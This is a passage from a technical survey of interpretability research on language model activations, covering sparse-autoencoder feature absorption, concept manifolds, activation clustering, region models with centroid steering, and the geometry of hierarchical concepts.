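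One cluster in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. Its central "hub" feature is active in all of these phrases, while other features distinguish "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" feature is more active than the "all of" feature for "many of", but less active for "almost all of". Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster in layer 18, which makes it less likely that the cluster is an artifact of one SAE. But when they used a layer 12 SAE with about 22 active features per token instead of 80, the phrases formed more distinct categories. The model probably represents these differences in quantity, but how much the features blend seems to depend on the SAE.

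### When the general feature goes silent

A theme is still easy to find after splitting because its parts remain recognisable. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a more serious problem, in which a general feature does not activate on some of the examples it should cover. A more specific feature activates instead, and its direction includes the general concept.

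The SAE's training penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and the word "short" along (0, 1), so that the token "short" is at (1, 1). An SAE with one feature along each direction needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. But if the "short" feature points along (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the token by itself with an activation of about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good, with fewer active features and a lower total activation.

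Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in an SAE trained on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature occur only when another, more frequent one did. The SAE's version of the frequent feature no longer activated when the rarer feature was present, and the SAE's direction for the rarer feature became a mixture of both features' directions.

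They found the same pattern in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One SAE feature was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although a linear probe could read the first letter of "short" and the model could spell it. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its cosine with the probe's direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the S feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they removed the probe's direction from the feature before ablating it, the effect disappeared.

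The absorption rate is the share of tokens on which the probe is correct, all the general features are inactive, and a single specific feature clearly has the largest effect on the answer. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including SAEs for Qwen and Llama models. Rates were higher in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer active at once. The measure probably misses many cases because it excludes tokens where several features contribute to the effect or where the general feature is weakly active. All the measurements concern first letters, but the explanation applies to any general concept that always accompanies a specific one, as "bird" does "owl".

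The parent concept at the centre of a group can therefore be missing from the dictionary even though the model still represents it. If every bird had its own feature that also contained "bird", an SAE might not learn a general "bird" feature. Absorption also hides the link between general and specific features, because they may seem to exclude each other on individual tokens. Counting joint activity over whole passages is less sensitive to this, since the general feature may be active on another word nearby. The shared direction remains, but it can be weak, as the cosine of 0.12 shows.

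### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts vary continuously or repeat in a cycle. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations for days of the week, temperatures and colours lie along curved shapes with few dimensions, which researchers call manifolds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that these shapes affect the output. When the researchers gradually moved activations from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's word probabilities changed smoothly.

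They distinguish three ways in which an SAE might represent such a shape:

| Outcome | Features that are active along the shape |
|---|---|
| Capture | The same few features everywhere, at changing strengths |
| Shattering | A nearly separate set of features for each part |
| Dilution | Many overlapping features, with no small set that is enough |

On artificial data with known shapes, SAEs came closest to capturing the shapes when about four features were active per input. They shattered the shapes when fewer were active and diluted them when more were. Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each shape, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the reconstruction kept improving well after there were more features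 than dimensions in the shape, so the SAEs had diluted the shapes.

Most of the features covered only part of a shape. Among the features for calendar years, some were active on years with the same last digit, and others tracked the decade. A researcher who looked at just one feature might label it "years ending in 7" and miss the timeline.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested which measures could sort features back into their groups, using three features each for colours, days and temperatures. Cosine similarity between the dictionary directions did not separate the groups. Conditional co-activation, which is how often one feature is active given that another is, worked much better. So did an Ising model, a method from physics that estimates the link between two features after accounting for how often each is active and for the influence of all the others. In this model, a strong negative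 link also counts as a sign of a shared group, because features for different days may exclude each other on a given token. Applied to a full dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

Angles can contain some information about two or three very broad groups but be too imprecise to identify narrow ones, so this result need not conflict with the match between angles and lobes in Gemma-2-2B. The test with nine features is also too small to show how often angles fail. For these curved concepts, it is clearer which structure comes from the model. Their shapes appear in the activations without any SAE and affect the output, while the SAE creates the division into features. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why SAEs trained separately on the same model can learn different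 features. They regard regrouping features afterwards as a workaround, since features that respond to several things can blur the groups.

### Clusters without a dictionary

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) group activations directly, as do methods that divide activation space into regions. They recorded the residual stream vectors of 100,000 tokens from 5,000 sentences at every layer of nine models, including GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models. At each layer, they compressed the vectors to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then looked for dense clusters of any shape and left isolated tokens unassigned.

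About 65% of tokens belonged to a cluster in early layers and 40% in late ones, with a median of 45%. The median score for cluster separation was 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. The method can find curved clusters, but it finds round ones just as easily, so these results don't show that most concepts are curved.

To compare two layers, Specht and colleagues measured how similar each pair of tokens' cluster memberships were at each layer. Their alignment score is 1 minus the average difference between the two layers' similarities. Two tokens that belong to no cluster count as similar, so the absolute scores are hard to interpret, but comparisons between scores can still be informative. In several of the larger models, similar layers formed two blocks, one in the middle and one near the end. Clusters matched well between Qwen models of different sizes but only weakly between Qwen and Llama.

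A language model labelled the clusters in two models of similar size. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 46% were about meaning and 45% about syntax, compared with 40% and 53% in Qwen3-8B. The share of purely syntactic clusters stayed high for the first half of the Llama model and the first two-thirds of the Qwen model. In later layers, clusters that combined syntax and meaning became more common. More than 93% of clusters in both models reflected the current token rather than the next one. The clusters therefore mostly group similar inputs, and may not promote a common set of words.

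Some clusters group meanings across languages. In Qwen3-4B, Specht and colleagues found an average overlap in cluster membership of 0.245 between English sentences and their Mandarin translations, compared with 0.196 between randomly paired sentences. In GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, the overlap was 0.141 for translations and 0.140 for random pairs.

Groups found without an SAE depend on the settings for compression and clustering rather than on a dictionary. Specht and colleagues used the same settings for all layers and models, which makes the comparisons fairer but doesn't show that other settings would produce the same clusters. They also did not intervene on any cluster, so the study doesn't show that the model uses the clusters.

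### Topics as weighted sets of features

Topic models are statistical methods that find themes in a collection of documents, usually from words that occur together. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, replaced the words with SAE features from layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B. For each document, they counted the tokens on which a feature's activation was above the 80th percentile of its nonzero activations. They then adapted three existing topic models to these counts. Each topic is a set of weighted features. In one topic from a collection of US bills, features for immigration status, government policy and labour conditions had high weights.

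A topic also defines a direction for steering. If βᵢ is the weight of feature i and wᵢ is its dictionary direction, the steering vector is

s = (sum of βᵢwᵢ) / |sum of βᵢwᵢ|

With the activation a measured from the SAE's constant offset, steering replaces the part of a that lies along s:

a_steered = a − (a · s)s + λs

Setting λ to 0 ablates the topic, and larger values strengthen it.

Zheng and colleagues had a language model judge which topics better described a document. Topics based on SAE features beat the corresponding word-based topics in 42 of 48 comparisons across eight document collections. In a smaller test, rankings by 68 people largely agreed with the judge's. This shows that SAE features are useful for describing documents, but the model they come from may not group them in the same way.

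The steering results are more relevant to the model itself. For one of the three methods, the judge saw equal numbers of steered and unsteered texts and picked the one that best fitted the topic. It chose a steered text in 84–99% of cases, depending on the collection, compared with 50% expected if steering had no effect. About 80% of these choices came from the three highest of five steering strengths. At the highest, the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the unsteered model predicts it, rose from about 6 to between 11 and 20. Steering vectors that used all of a topic's features favoured documents on the topic more than vectors that used only the top one, five or ten, so the features with smaller weights also contribute to the theme. Zheng and colleagues did not compare their method with steering by a simple difference of means, so it is unclear how much the SAE adds.

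Some of these groups may reflect the documents as much as the model or the dictionary. For bills and Wikipedia articles, more than 70% of the feature-based topics had a correlation of at least 0.5 with a topic found from word counts alone. For short Reddit comments and poems, almost none did, so the features captured something that word counts missed.

### Selective features and surface form

A small study of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 9B suggests that the most distinctive features can be a poor guide to a group's theme. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* uses 241 sets of texts, most of which express one idea in three forms, with more or less specialised notation. When two forms of the same topic were compared, the features most selective for each overlapped little, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.18 in Gemma, and about a third of the comparisons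 showed no overlap.

When the study compared the activations of all SAE features together, texts grouped by topic. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was 0.50 for texts on the same topic and 0.14 for texts on different ones. In Gemma, the figures were 0.83 and 0.70. The most selective features therefore mostly tracked syntax, while meaning was spread over many less selective features.

These averages are weaker evidence for grouping by meaning than they appear. The topics include Python code, formal language and conversation, which are defined partly by form. In Gemma, the grouping by topic appeared only in the last of the four layers tested. The study reports only moderate confidence that the results apply to other models. Still, the results are consistent with absorption, in which many specific features each carry part of a general concept. Removing a single selective feature from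 Gemma changed its answers in only 2 of 12 tests on mathematics and 4 of 32 on other subjects.

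## Regions of activation space and their centres

A theme can also be a region of the residual stream, with a centre and a few directions along which the activations inside it vary. Moving an activation towards the centre often makes the model write about the region's theme, and moving it along the local directions can shift the text towards a narrower topic. This approach needs no dictionary of features, but it has a similar weakness, because the method that finds the regions would divide up any set of activations, even one without natural clusters.

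### A centre and local directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a statistical model called a mixture of factor analyzers. It divides the activations at one layer into regions and treats each region as a stretched cloud of points. An activation x in region k has the form

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

The vector μ_k is the region's centroid. Each column of W_k is a local direction, and z contains one coordinate per column, which gives the activation's position along that direction. These coordinates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so a longer column means more variation along its direction. The last term, ε, is random noise that is independent in each dimension of the residual stream. Its variances form a diagonal matrix Ψ, which all regions share. The covariance of region k, which describes the shape of its cloud, is then

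C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

Here each region has its own dictionary of directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses the same dictionary for every activation. A direction that separates fantasy from spy fiction among texts about genres may mean nothing among texts about surgery.

The data determine the local subspace spanned by the columns of W_k but not the individual columns, because rotating the columns within that subspace leaves C_k unchanged. For example, if one column corresponded to fantasy and another to television, two mixtures of them would fit the data just as well.

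### Fitting the regions

Shafran and colleagues chose the initial centroids with K-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. All regions started with equal weight and random local directions. Gradient descent then adjusted the centroids, local directions, weights and noise variances together to make the observed activations as likely as possible. Using randomly chosen activations as the initial centroids instead was faster but led to a worse fit, so the regions depend partly on the starting point.

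To assign an activation to a region, they calculated each region's responsibility for it:

R_k(x) = π_k p(x | k) / (sum of π_j p(x | j) over all regions j)

where π_k is the region's weight and p(x | k) is the density of its cloud at x. Because this density takes the shape of the cloud into account, an activation doesn't always belong to the region with the nearest centroid. Suppose region A has its centroid at (0, 0) and a local direction of (3, 0), while region B has its centroid at (6, 0) and a local direction of (0, 3). Both have equal weight and a noise variance of 1. The activation (4, 0) is closer to B's centroid, but A extends towards it and B does not. A's responsibility is 0.77 and B's is 0.23.

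The reconstruction adds up what each region predicts, weighted by its responsibility:

x ≈ sum over k of R_k(x) × (μ_k + W_k ẑ_k)

where ẑ_k is the best estimate of the activation's coordinates in region k. In the example, A predicts (3.6, 0), because the model attributes a little of the distance to noise. B predicts its own centroid, since the activation is not displaced along B's local direction. The weighted sum is about (4.2, 0).

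Shafran and colleagues fitted 12 of these models, three each for layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. The three models for each layer had 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten local directions per region. Each fit used 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of general text.

### Broad and narrow regions

Some regions, which Shafran and colleagues call narrow, contain a single token or a fixed phrase, such as the word "in" in different contexts. Broad regions contain many different tokens that share a theme, such as films or emotions. To estimate how common each type is, they had the language model GPT-5-mini read 25 typical texts from each sampled region.

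In both models, the share of narrow regions rose as the number of regions grew. The rise was large in Gemma, but most of Llama's regions remained broad even with 32,000 regions. Gemma's activations therefore seem to cluster mainly by token, and Llama's mainly by topic. The text and layer depth don't explain this difference, because both models processed the same collection of text and the layers were at similar relative depths. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the models' normalisation and attention designs may explain it, but they did not test this.

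Local directions in broad regions more often separated meanings, while those in narrow regions more often separated forms, such as uppercase and lowercase letters. The share of directions that concerned meaning rose with the number of regions. This may be because, when a region contains only one token, much of the remaining variation comes from the token's context.

The labels for regions are more reliable than those for local directions. Three people and GPT-5-mini agreed perfectly on which of 29 regions were broad, though this is an easy judgement that mostly depends on whether the tokens are the same. On 58 local directions, the people agreed only weakly with each other, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5-mini's agreement with them was higher, at 0.44. People and GPT-5-mini rarely chose "no pattern", but people can also find patterns in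 random lists, as Geva and colleagues' baseline for value vectors showed.

### The film-genre region

Shafran and colleagues change an activation in two ways. The first moves it towards a region's centroid, and the second shifts it along the region's local directions:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

x′ = x + Wv

Here α is between 0 and 1, and v sets the size of the step along each local direction. The first formula equals x + α(μ − x). If x were the average of all text, this would be steering with a difference of means. For any other activation, it also removes a fraction α of whatever was specific to that activation.

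One broad region in Llama-3.1-8B covers genres of film, television and fiction. The two interventions promoted these tokens most:

| Intervention | Top tokens |
|---|---|
| Towards the centroid | thriller, horror, sitcom, fiction, romance, fantasy, comedy, novel |
| Along local direction 1 | fantasy, tale, RPG, adventure, realms |
| Along local direction 2 | sitcom, television, TV, series, show |
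| Along local direction 3 | detective, espionage, spy, thriller, saga |

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how the interventions combine. Average text is at (1, 0), and the mean of the two genres is at (4, 0). Moving halfway from the first point to the second gives (2.5, 0), where "film" has a score of 2.5 and "scary" and "funny" each have 1.25. Adding a local step of (0, 1) then leaves "film" at 2.5, raises "scary" to 2.25 and lowers "funny" to 0.25.

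The centroid mostly promotes the names of particular genres rather than a general word such as "genre". This doesn't show that the centroid is the model's representation of the parent concept, although other researchers use averages of specific concepts as parent directions.

A group of similar inputs can promote a varied set of words. In one narrow region, for example, all the activations come from the token "National", and the centroid promotes words that often follow that token, such as "Association", "Institute" and "Museum". One local direction promotes "League", "Football" and "Hockey", and another promotes "Commission", "Committee" and "Congress". These tables are qualitative evidence, since Shafran and colleagues selected the regions and a different rotation of the local directions would give different lists.

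### Themes that span several regions

A single region fits a theme poorly if the theme's activations follow a curved or irregular shape, but several regions can cover that shape together, as small flat tiles can cover a dome. Shafran and colleagues looked for such groups of regions, or neighbourhoods, by linking each region to those with the nearest centroids and following the links outwards. In one neighbourhood, separate regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings together covered the theme of emotions.

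A theme of this kind may have no useful centre. If four regions had centroids at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), their average would be (0, 0), where there might be no activations. Steering towards one region's centroid would then make more sense than steering towards the average of all four. Anthropic's emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also averages, but each represents a single emotion.

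Shafran and colleagues measured how often neighbouring regions share a theme. They took 670 regions from the models with 8,000 regions, found the three nearest neighbours of each, and used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each neighbour had the same theme. Of the 670 regions, 61% had at least one neighbour with the same theme, 36% had at least two, and 20% had three.

These figures imply that about 39% of neighbours shared a theme with their region. If theme-sharing neighbours were spread randomly across regions, we would expect 77% of regions to have at least one and only 6% to have three. Some regions therefore seem to belong to large neighbourhoods with one theme, while others have no related neighbours. It is unclear how much of this is due to chance or to the judge, because the study has no comparison with randomly chosen regions, and the judge, GPT-5-mini, could count themes as shared if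 they were "clearly related, even if a bit different".

### Regions compared with SAE features

A region model describes most activations as a centroid plus local variation around it, while an SAE adds up many features. Shafran and colleagues took 50 activations for each method and measured what share of the total length of the parts in these descriptions came from parts that were interpretable in context. The share averaged 96% for regions and 29% for SAEs.

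The gap is large, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Graduate students judged the local variation in a region by whether an activation's neighbours shared a concept that distant activations lacked, while a language model judged SAE features by whether an existing description fitted the context. A centroid can also be long because it includes whatever all activations have in common, and all of that length counts as interpretable if the region's label fits.

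Neither the region model nor the SAE reconstructed activations better in every layer. With 32,000 regions, the region model's squared error was 35% higher than the SAE's in layer 6 of Gemma and 18% higher in layer 22 of Llama. It was 3% lower in layer 18 of Gemma and about a sixth of the SAE's in layer 8 of Llama. Replacing each activation with its nearest K-means centroid gave an error 1.3 to 1.5 times that of the region model, so the local directions capture a substantial part of the variation.

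A region model can also fail on unusual text. If an activation lies far from everything in the training data, the model still assigns it to some region, even if none fits.

### Changing what the model knows about an entity

The MIB benchmark tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries specific information. One set of tasks uses an entity's continent, language or country, and another uses the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Shafran and colleagues learned a mask that selects relevant centroids and local directions, intervened only on those, and measured how often the model's answer changed as intended. They then repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B using only the centroids.

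| Task | SAE features | Principal components | Regions | Centroids only | Supervised subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7% | 70.0% | 85.7% | 86% | 84.2% |
| Language | 58.9% | 56.0% | 64.0% | 64% | 69.7% |
| Country | 56.1% | 53.0% | 60.0% | 59% | 67.7% |
| Multiple choice | 64.9% | 77.9% | 80.2% | 39% | 92.0% |

Principal components are the directions along which all activations vary most. The supervised method learns the best subspace for each task from labelled examples.

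The centroids alone are enough for facts about entities, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions falls from 80% to 39% without the local directions. Questions that differ only in the position of the correct answer probably produce activations in the same regions, so the centroids don't distinguish them.

These results do not show that the model needs separate regions. When Shafran and colleagues used a single region with the same number of local directions, it did equally well on the entity tasks. It reached only 35% on multiple choice, which they interpret as evidence that complex information requires local directions. But principal components, which are the same for all activations, reached 77.9%. In Llama-3.1-8B, principal components did better than the regions (74.3% to 70.5%). The single region had at most 50 directions, which may have been too few.

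The comparison with SAEs also gives the regions an advantage, because Shafran and colleagues fitted new region models to the benchmark's own training examples, whereas the SAEs were trained on general text. These new models had 25 to 250 regions each, so the results concern much smaller region models than those that contain the film-genre region.

### Steering towards a centroid

For the large region models, Shafran and colleagues tested whether a centroid can control what a language model writes. They randomly chose 250 centroids per layer and moved each model's activations towards one of them while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they matched the region's description and for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best of 15 steering strengths.

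Centroids did better than SAE features and differences of means in most settings. They roughly doubled the median score in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama-3.1-8B, they raised it by about a third, except at layer 8. Prompting and ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled examples, did better than centroids. Using more regions did not consistently improve results.

The gain came from stronger concepts, not fluency, which was slightly lower. In layer 18 of Gemma, fluency averaged 0.85–0.90 with centroids and 1.00 with SAE features.

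Moving the activation towards the centroid worked better than adding the centroid to it. When Shafran and colleagues added the centroid instead in layer 18 of Gemma, the average score fell from 0.24 to 0.12. A centroid includes the part that all activations share, so adding it counts that part twice. For SAE features, adding worked slightly better than moving towards them.

However, the methods were tested on different concepts. Steering with centroids targeted the themes of regions, while steering with SAE features or differences of means targeted the descriptions of SAE features. If the themes of regions are broader, they may be easier to write about, which would raise the centroids' scores even if centroids are not better steering targets.

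Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) removed this problem in *MAxBench* by giving every method the same six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They fitted models with 9,000 regions to four language models. For each concept, they selected the region whose responsibility was highest on texts about the concept relative to other texts. They then moved activations towards random points in that region and scored the output from 0 to 2. A high score required text that expressed the concept, read fluently, followed the original instruction and covered many examples of the concept (for animals, not only mammals).

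| Language model | Regions | SAE features | Labelled mean and directions | Labelled mean only | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.40 | 0.99 | 1.59 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.30 | 0.89 | 1.26 | 0.31 | 1.61 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.32 | 1.71 |

The two methods with a labelled mean start from the average activation just before a word that belongs to the concept. One samples points along directions that separate the concept's members, and the other samples in all directions around the mean.

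Regions did better than SAE features in two of the language models and worse in the other two, including the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The scores varied a lot between concepts. For days of the week, regions scored 1.34 in Gemma-3-1B but 0.32 in Llama, where SAE features scored 1.40. A region model learns its regions without information about which concepts a researcher will test, so it may not have a suitable region for every concept.

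The benchmark gives stronger evidence that the centre matters. For methods that learned from labelled examples, sampling around the concept's mean worked better than sampling around the origin in all four language models. Appapogu and colleagues attribute much of the advantage of these methods to the mean rather than the choice of directions. But the mean was nearly enough on its own only in Gemma-3-1B, and scores in the other three models were much lower without suitable directions. The SAE features had no mean to start from, which may explain part of their lower scores.

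### Whether the regions are natural clusters

A model fitted with 8,000 regions will produce 8,000 regions whether or not the activations form natural clusters. Suppose that activations for temperatures were spread evenly between "freezing" and "boiling". A model with ten regions would still divide them into ten groups. Each group would have a sensible label, such as "cool" or "hot", and its neighbours would have similar ones. We would therefore expect coherent labels and related neighbours if similar texts have similar activations, even without natural clusters.

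Researchers also choose the number of regions. Reconstruction improved when the number rose from 1,000 to 8,000, and improved less from 8,000 to 32,000, so these results don't identify one correct number. Gemma's regions became narrower as their number grew, so its proportion of broad regions is weak evidence of how many themes the model has. The finding that Llama's regions stay mostly broad is more robust because it holds at all three region counts.

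Even real clusters may not match themes. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) compared clusters of text embeddings with labels based on the text alone for 750 answers to the request "Write a metaphor about time". Every clustering method found more than two clusters, but the labels showed one dominant image for time and many rare ones. The study concerns whole answers rather than residual stream activations, but a region model has the same limitation because it identifies dense clouds of points rather than shared content.

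The steering results don't depend on natural clusters, because a centroid can be a good target even if the borders of its region are arbitrary. The same is true of the finding that centroids alone can change an entity's continent. But the number of regions, their borders and the share of regions with a related neighbour (61%) depend on how the researchers divided the space.

### Regions in the model's own behaviour

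Better evidence for natural regions would come from how the language model's output changes as its activations change. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations of two prompts after the first layer and gradually moved from one to the other. For three pairs of dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, the final vector hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For three pairs of similar prompts, it changed steadily. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the dissimilar prompts lie in different "stable regions", within which small changes to the activations have little effect on the output.

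Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training. Models with random weights showed almost no jump, so training creates the pattern. Janiak and colleagues found similar results in several model families, but not in Gemma, one of the two families where Shafran and colleagues fitted regions.

These stable regions may correspond more closely to the next token than to the prompt's theme. One dissimilar pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". Both are about a house, but they need different continuations.

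Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared real activations with artificial ones that had the same mean and covariance. They drew a circle through two activations, passed points on it through several layers, and measured how quickly the output changed from point to point. The path between two real activations usually had a stretch where the output changed quickly, which acts as a barrier between them. Pairs of artificial activations generally had no such barrier. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.94–0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

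This is evidence that the model itself separates activations, but not that it separates them by theme. The activations came from random positions in random documents, and the low-speed areas, or basins, surround individual activations. There could be a barrier between the activations from two texts about horror films even if both belonged to the same fitted region.

Some basins correspond to broader properties. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for refusing a request and another for complying. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. They also found basins for English, Chinese and Greek, and the English one covered a much wider range of angles. When they steered the model from English to Chinese, they adjusted the steering strength for each activation so that the activation landed in the Chinese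 basin. This produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than steering with a fixed strength.

The reason the basins exist is less certain. Finlayson and colleagues propose that later layers correct errors by pulling unusual activations back towards normal ones. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) suggests that the flat stretches around activations could instead arise because training makes the model robust to small changes, without any mechanism that corrects errors. Under either explanation, a model could have real basins whose borders differ from those of the fitted regions.

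## General and specific concepts

Many concepts belong to a more general one, as "trout" does to "fish" and "fish" to "animal". In the vectors that a language model uses to score words, a specific concept is roughly its parent concept plus a component at right angles to it. Simple statistics about which words occur near each other can produce almost the same arrangement, so this arrangement isn't evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. In the middle layers, researchers can usually read a concept's parent from its activation, but they are less successful at changing what the model treats as the parent.

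### A parent plus a refinement

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from the premise that adding the vector for a concept such as "animal" to the model's final vector should make animal words more likely. It should not make "dog" more likely relative to "cat", or birds more likely relative to fish, because the vector would then be a mixture of "animal" and something more specific.

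This requirement largely determines the geometry. Let a be the vector for "animal" and g(y) the unembedding row of token y, after a rescaling explained below. Adding a to the final vector changes the log odds between two tokens by

change in log(P(y₁) / P(y₂)) = a · g(y₁) − a · g(y₂)

The odds between any two animal words, such as "dog" and "cat", stay the same only if both words have the same dot product with a. The same is true of any two words that aren't about animals. Park and colleagues choose the origin so that the non-animal words have a dot product of zero with a, and choose the length of a so that every animal word has a dot product of |a|².

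Now let b be the vector for "bird". The difference b − a favours birds over other animals, which is a choice within the category "animal". In the rescaled space, the vector that changes a concept points the same way as the difference between the words it separates. If a had any component along b − a, adding a would therefore change the odds between birds and other animals. To avoid this, the two must be at right angles:

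a · (b − a) = 0

The vector for "bird" is the "animal" vector **a** plus a refinement r_bird, and the vector for "fish" is **a** plus a refinement r_fish. To change bird to fish, the model only has to add r_fish − r_bird. Both refinements are at right angles to **a**, so the component along **a** doesn't change.

Suppose a is (1, 0), "bird" is (1, 1) and "fish" is (1, −1). Suppose also that the token "owl" has the row (1, 1), "trout" has (1, −1) and "car" has (0, 0).

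| Final vector | owl | trout | car | Share of animal words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 96% |
| Halfway from bird to fish (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 94% |
| Bird changed to fish (2, −1) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 96% |
| "Animal" added to the original (3, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 98% |

The middle columns show scores. Changing bird to fish swaps the scores of "owl" and "trout". Adding "animal" raises both scores by 1, so their relative odds stay the same. The total probability of animal words dips slightly halfway through the change from bird to fish, because moving at right angles to "animal" keeps the component along "animal" fixed but not the sum of the probabilities.

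The rescaling, called whitening, subtracts the average unembedding row and stretches the space so that the rows vary equally in every direction. The model's predictions stay the same as long as the final vectors undergo the opposite stretch, but the angles between vectors change. When Park and colleagues skipped this step, their estimated parents and refinements were no longer nearly perpendicular.

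The theory covers only the final vector and the unembedding, and each word must be a single token. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of earlier layers as an open question. As Lee and colleagues point out, proofs about the last layer can't justify claims about earlier ones.

### The cosine test

Park and colleagues tested the theory with WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations. A concept's word list includes the words for everything below it, so "dog" is on the lists for both "mammal" and "animal". In Gemma-2B, 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts had at least 50 single-token words. For each of these concepts, the researchers looked for a direction along which its words had a high average value but little spread. Averaging the words' rows is a simpler way to estimate the direction, but the words' positions varied more along the result.

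When they estimated the vectors from 70% of the words, the other 30% were close to the predicted position on average, while random words were close to zero. After they shuffled which row belonged to which word, the held-out words were also close to zero. Many WordNet concepts therefore have a shared direction in the unembedding.

To test for right angles, they calculated

cos(child − parent, parent) = (child − parent) · parent / (|child − parent| × |parent|)

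The theory predicts a cosine of 0, and the measured cosines were close to 0 across the noun and verb hierarchies in Gemma-2B and the noun hierarchy in LLaMA-3-8B. However, a cosine near 0 can have several causes, and the controls exclude only some of them, so the results are harder to interpret than they seem.

In one control, Park and colleagues replaced the true parent with a random concept, and the cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference moved far from 0. Lee and colleagues object that this contrast is largely trivial, because unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If the child is (0, 1) and an unrelated "parent" is (1, 0), the difference is (−1, 1), and its cosine with the parent is −0.71. The control therefore shows little more than that a child overlaps with its true parent.

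In another control, they shuffled the rows among the words, which removes any link to meaning, and the cosine was still close to 0. This happens because the parent's word list contains the child's. Suppose we group "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus" into a meaningless category, and their vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and "toaster" minus this average is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). The dot product of the average and this difference is zero.

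*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied the same code to categories of random objects and found much the same geometry as for animals. An untrained unembedding also produced this geometry. Whitening contributes to the result because it pushes the word vectors towards right angles with one another. It could make them exactly perpendicular if there were at least as many dimensions as tokens, but Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can do this only approximately.

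The same analysis found that words for joy were roughly at right angles to "sadness", although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. It includes a similar objection to another result from Park and colleagues, that the vectors for mammals, birds and fish form the corners of a triangle. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, which random points in a high-dimensional space almost never do.

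Park and colleagues' best answer to these objections is a third control. They estimated each child and parent from separate random samples of 70% of their words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosine stayed close to 0 with the real rows but moved to about −0.2 with shuffled rows. They conclude that the right angles reflect meaning and not only overlapping word lists.

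Sampling offers a fairly simple explanation for the shift to −0.2, though. For unrelated vectors and plain averages, the expected cosine is about −0.24 if half of the parent's words belong to the child. In that case, the parent vector reflects only the words in its own sample, and the child's sample includes just some of them. Real words in a category also share a direction, so the choice of sample matters less. This control is therefore good evidence that the words in a WordNet category share something, but weaker evidence that the model keeps the levels of a hierarchy separate.

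Park and colleagues also calculated how adding a parent direction affects individual words. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, as the theory predicts. But the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds between a particular reptile word and a particular mammal word often changed by a factor of three or more. The calculation used the same words as the estimate of the direction, which probably makes the separation look somewhat cleaner than it is.

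### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

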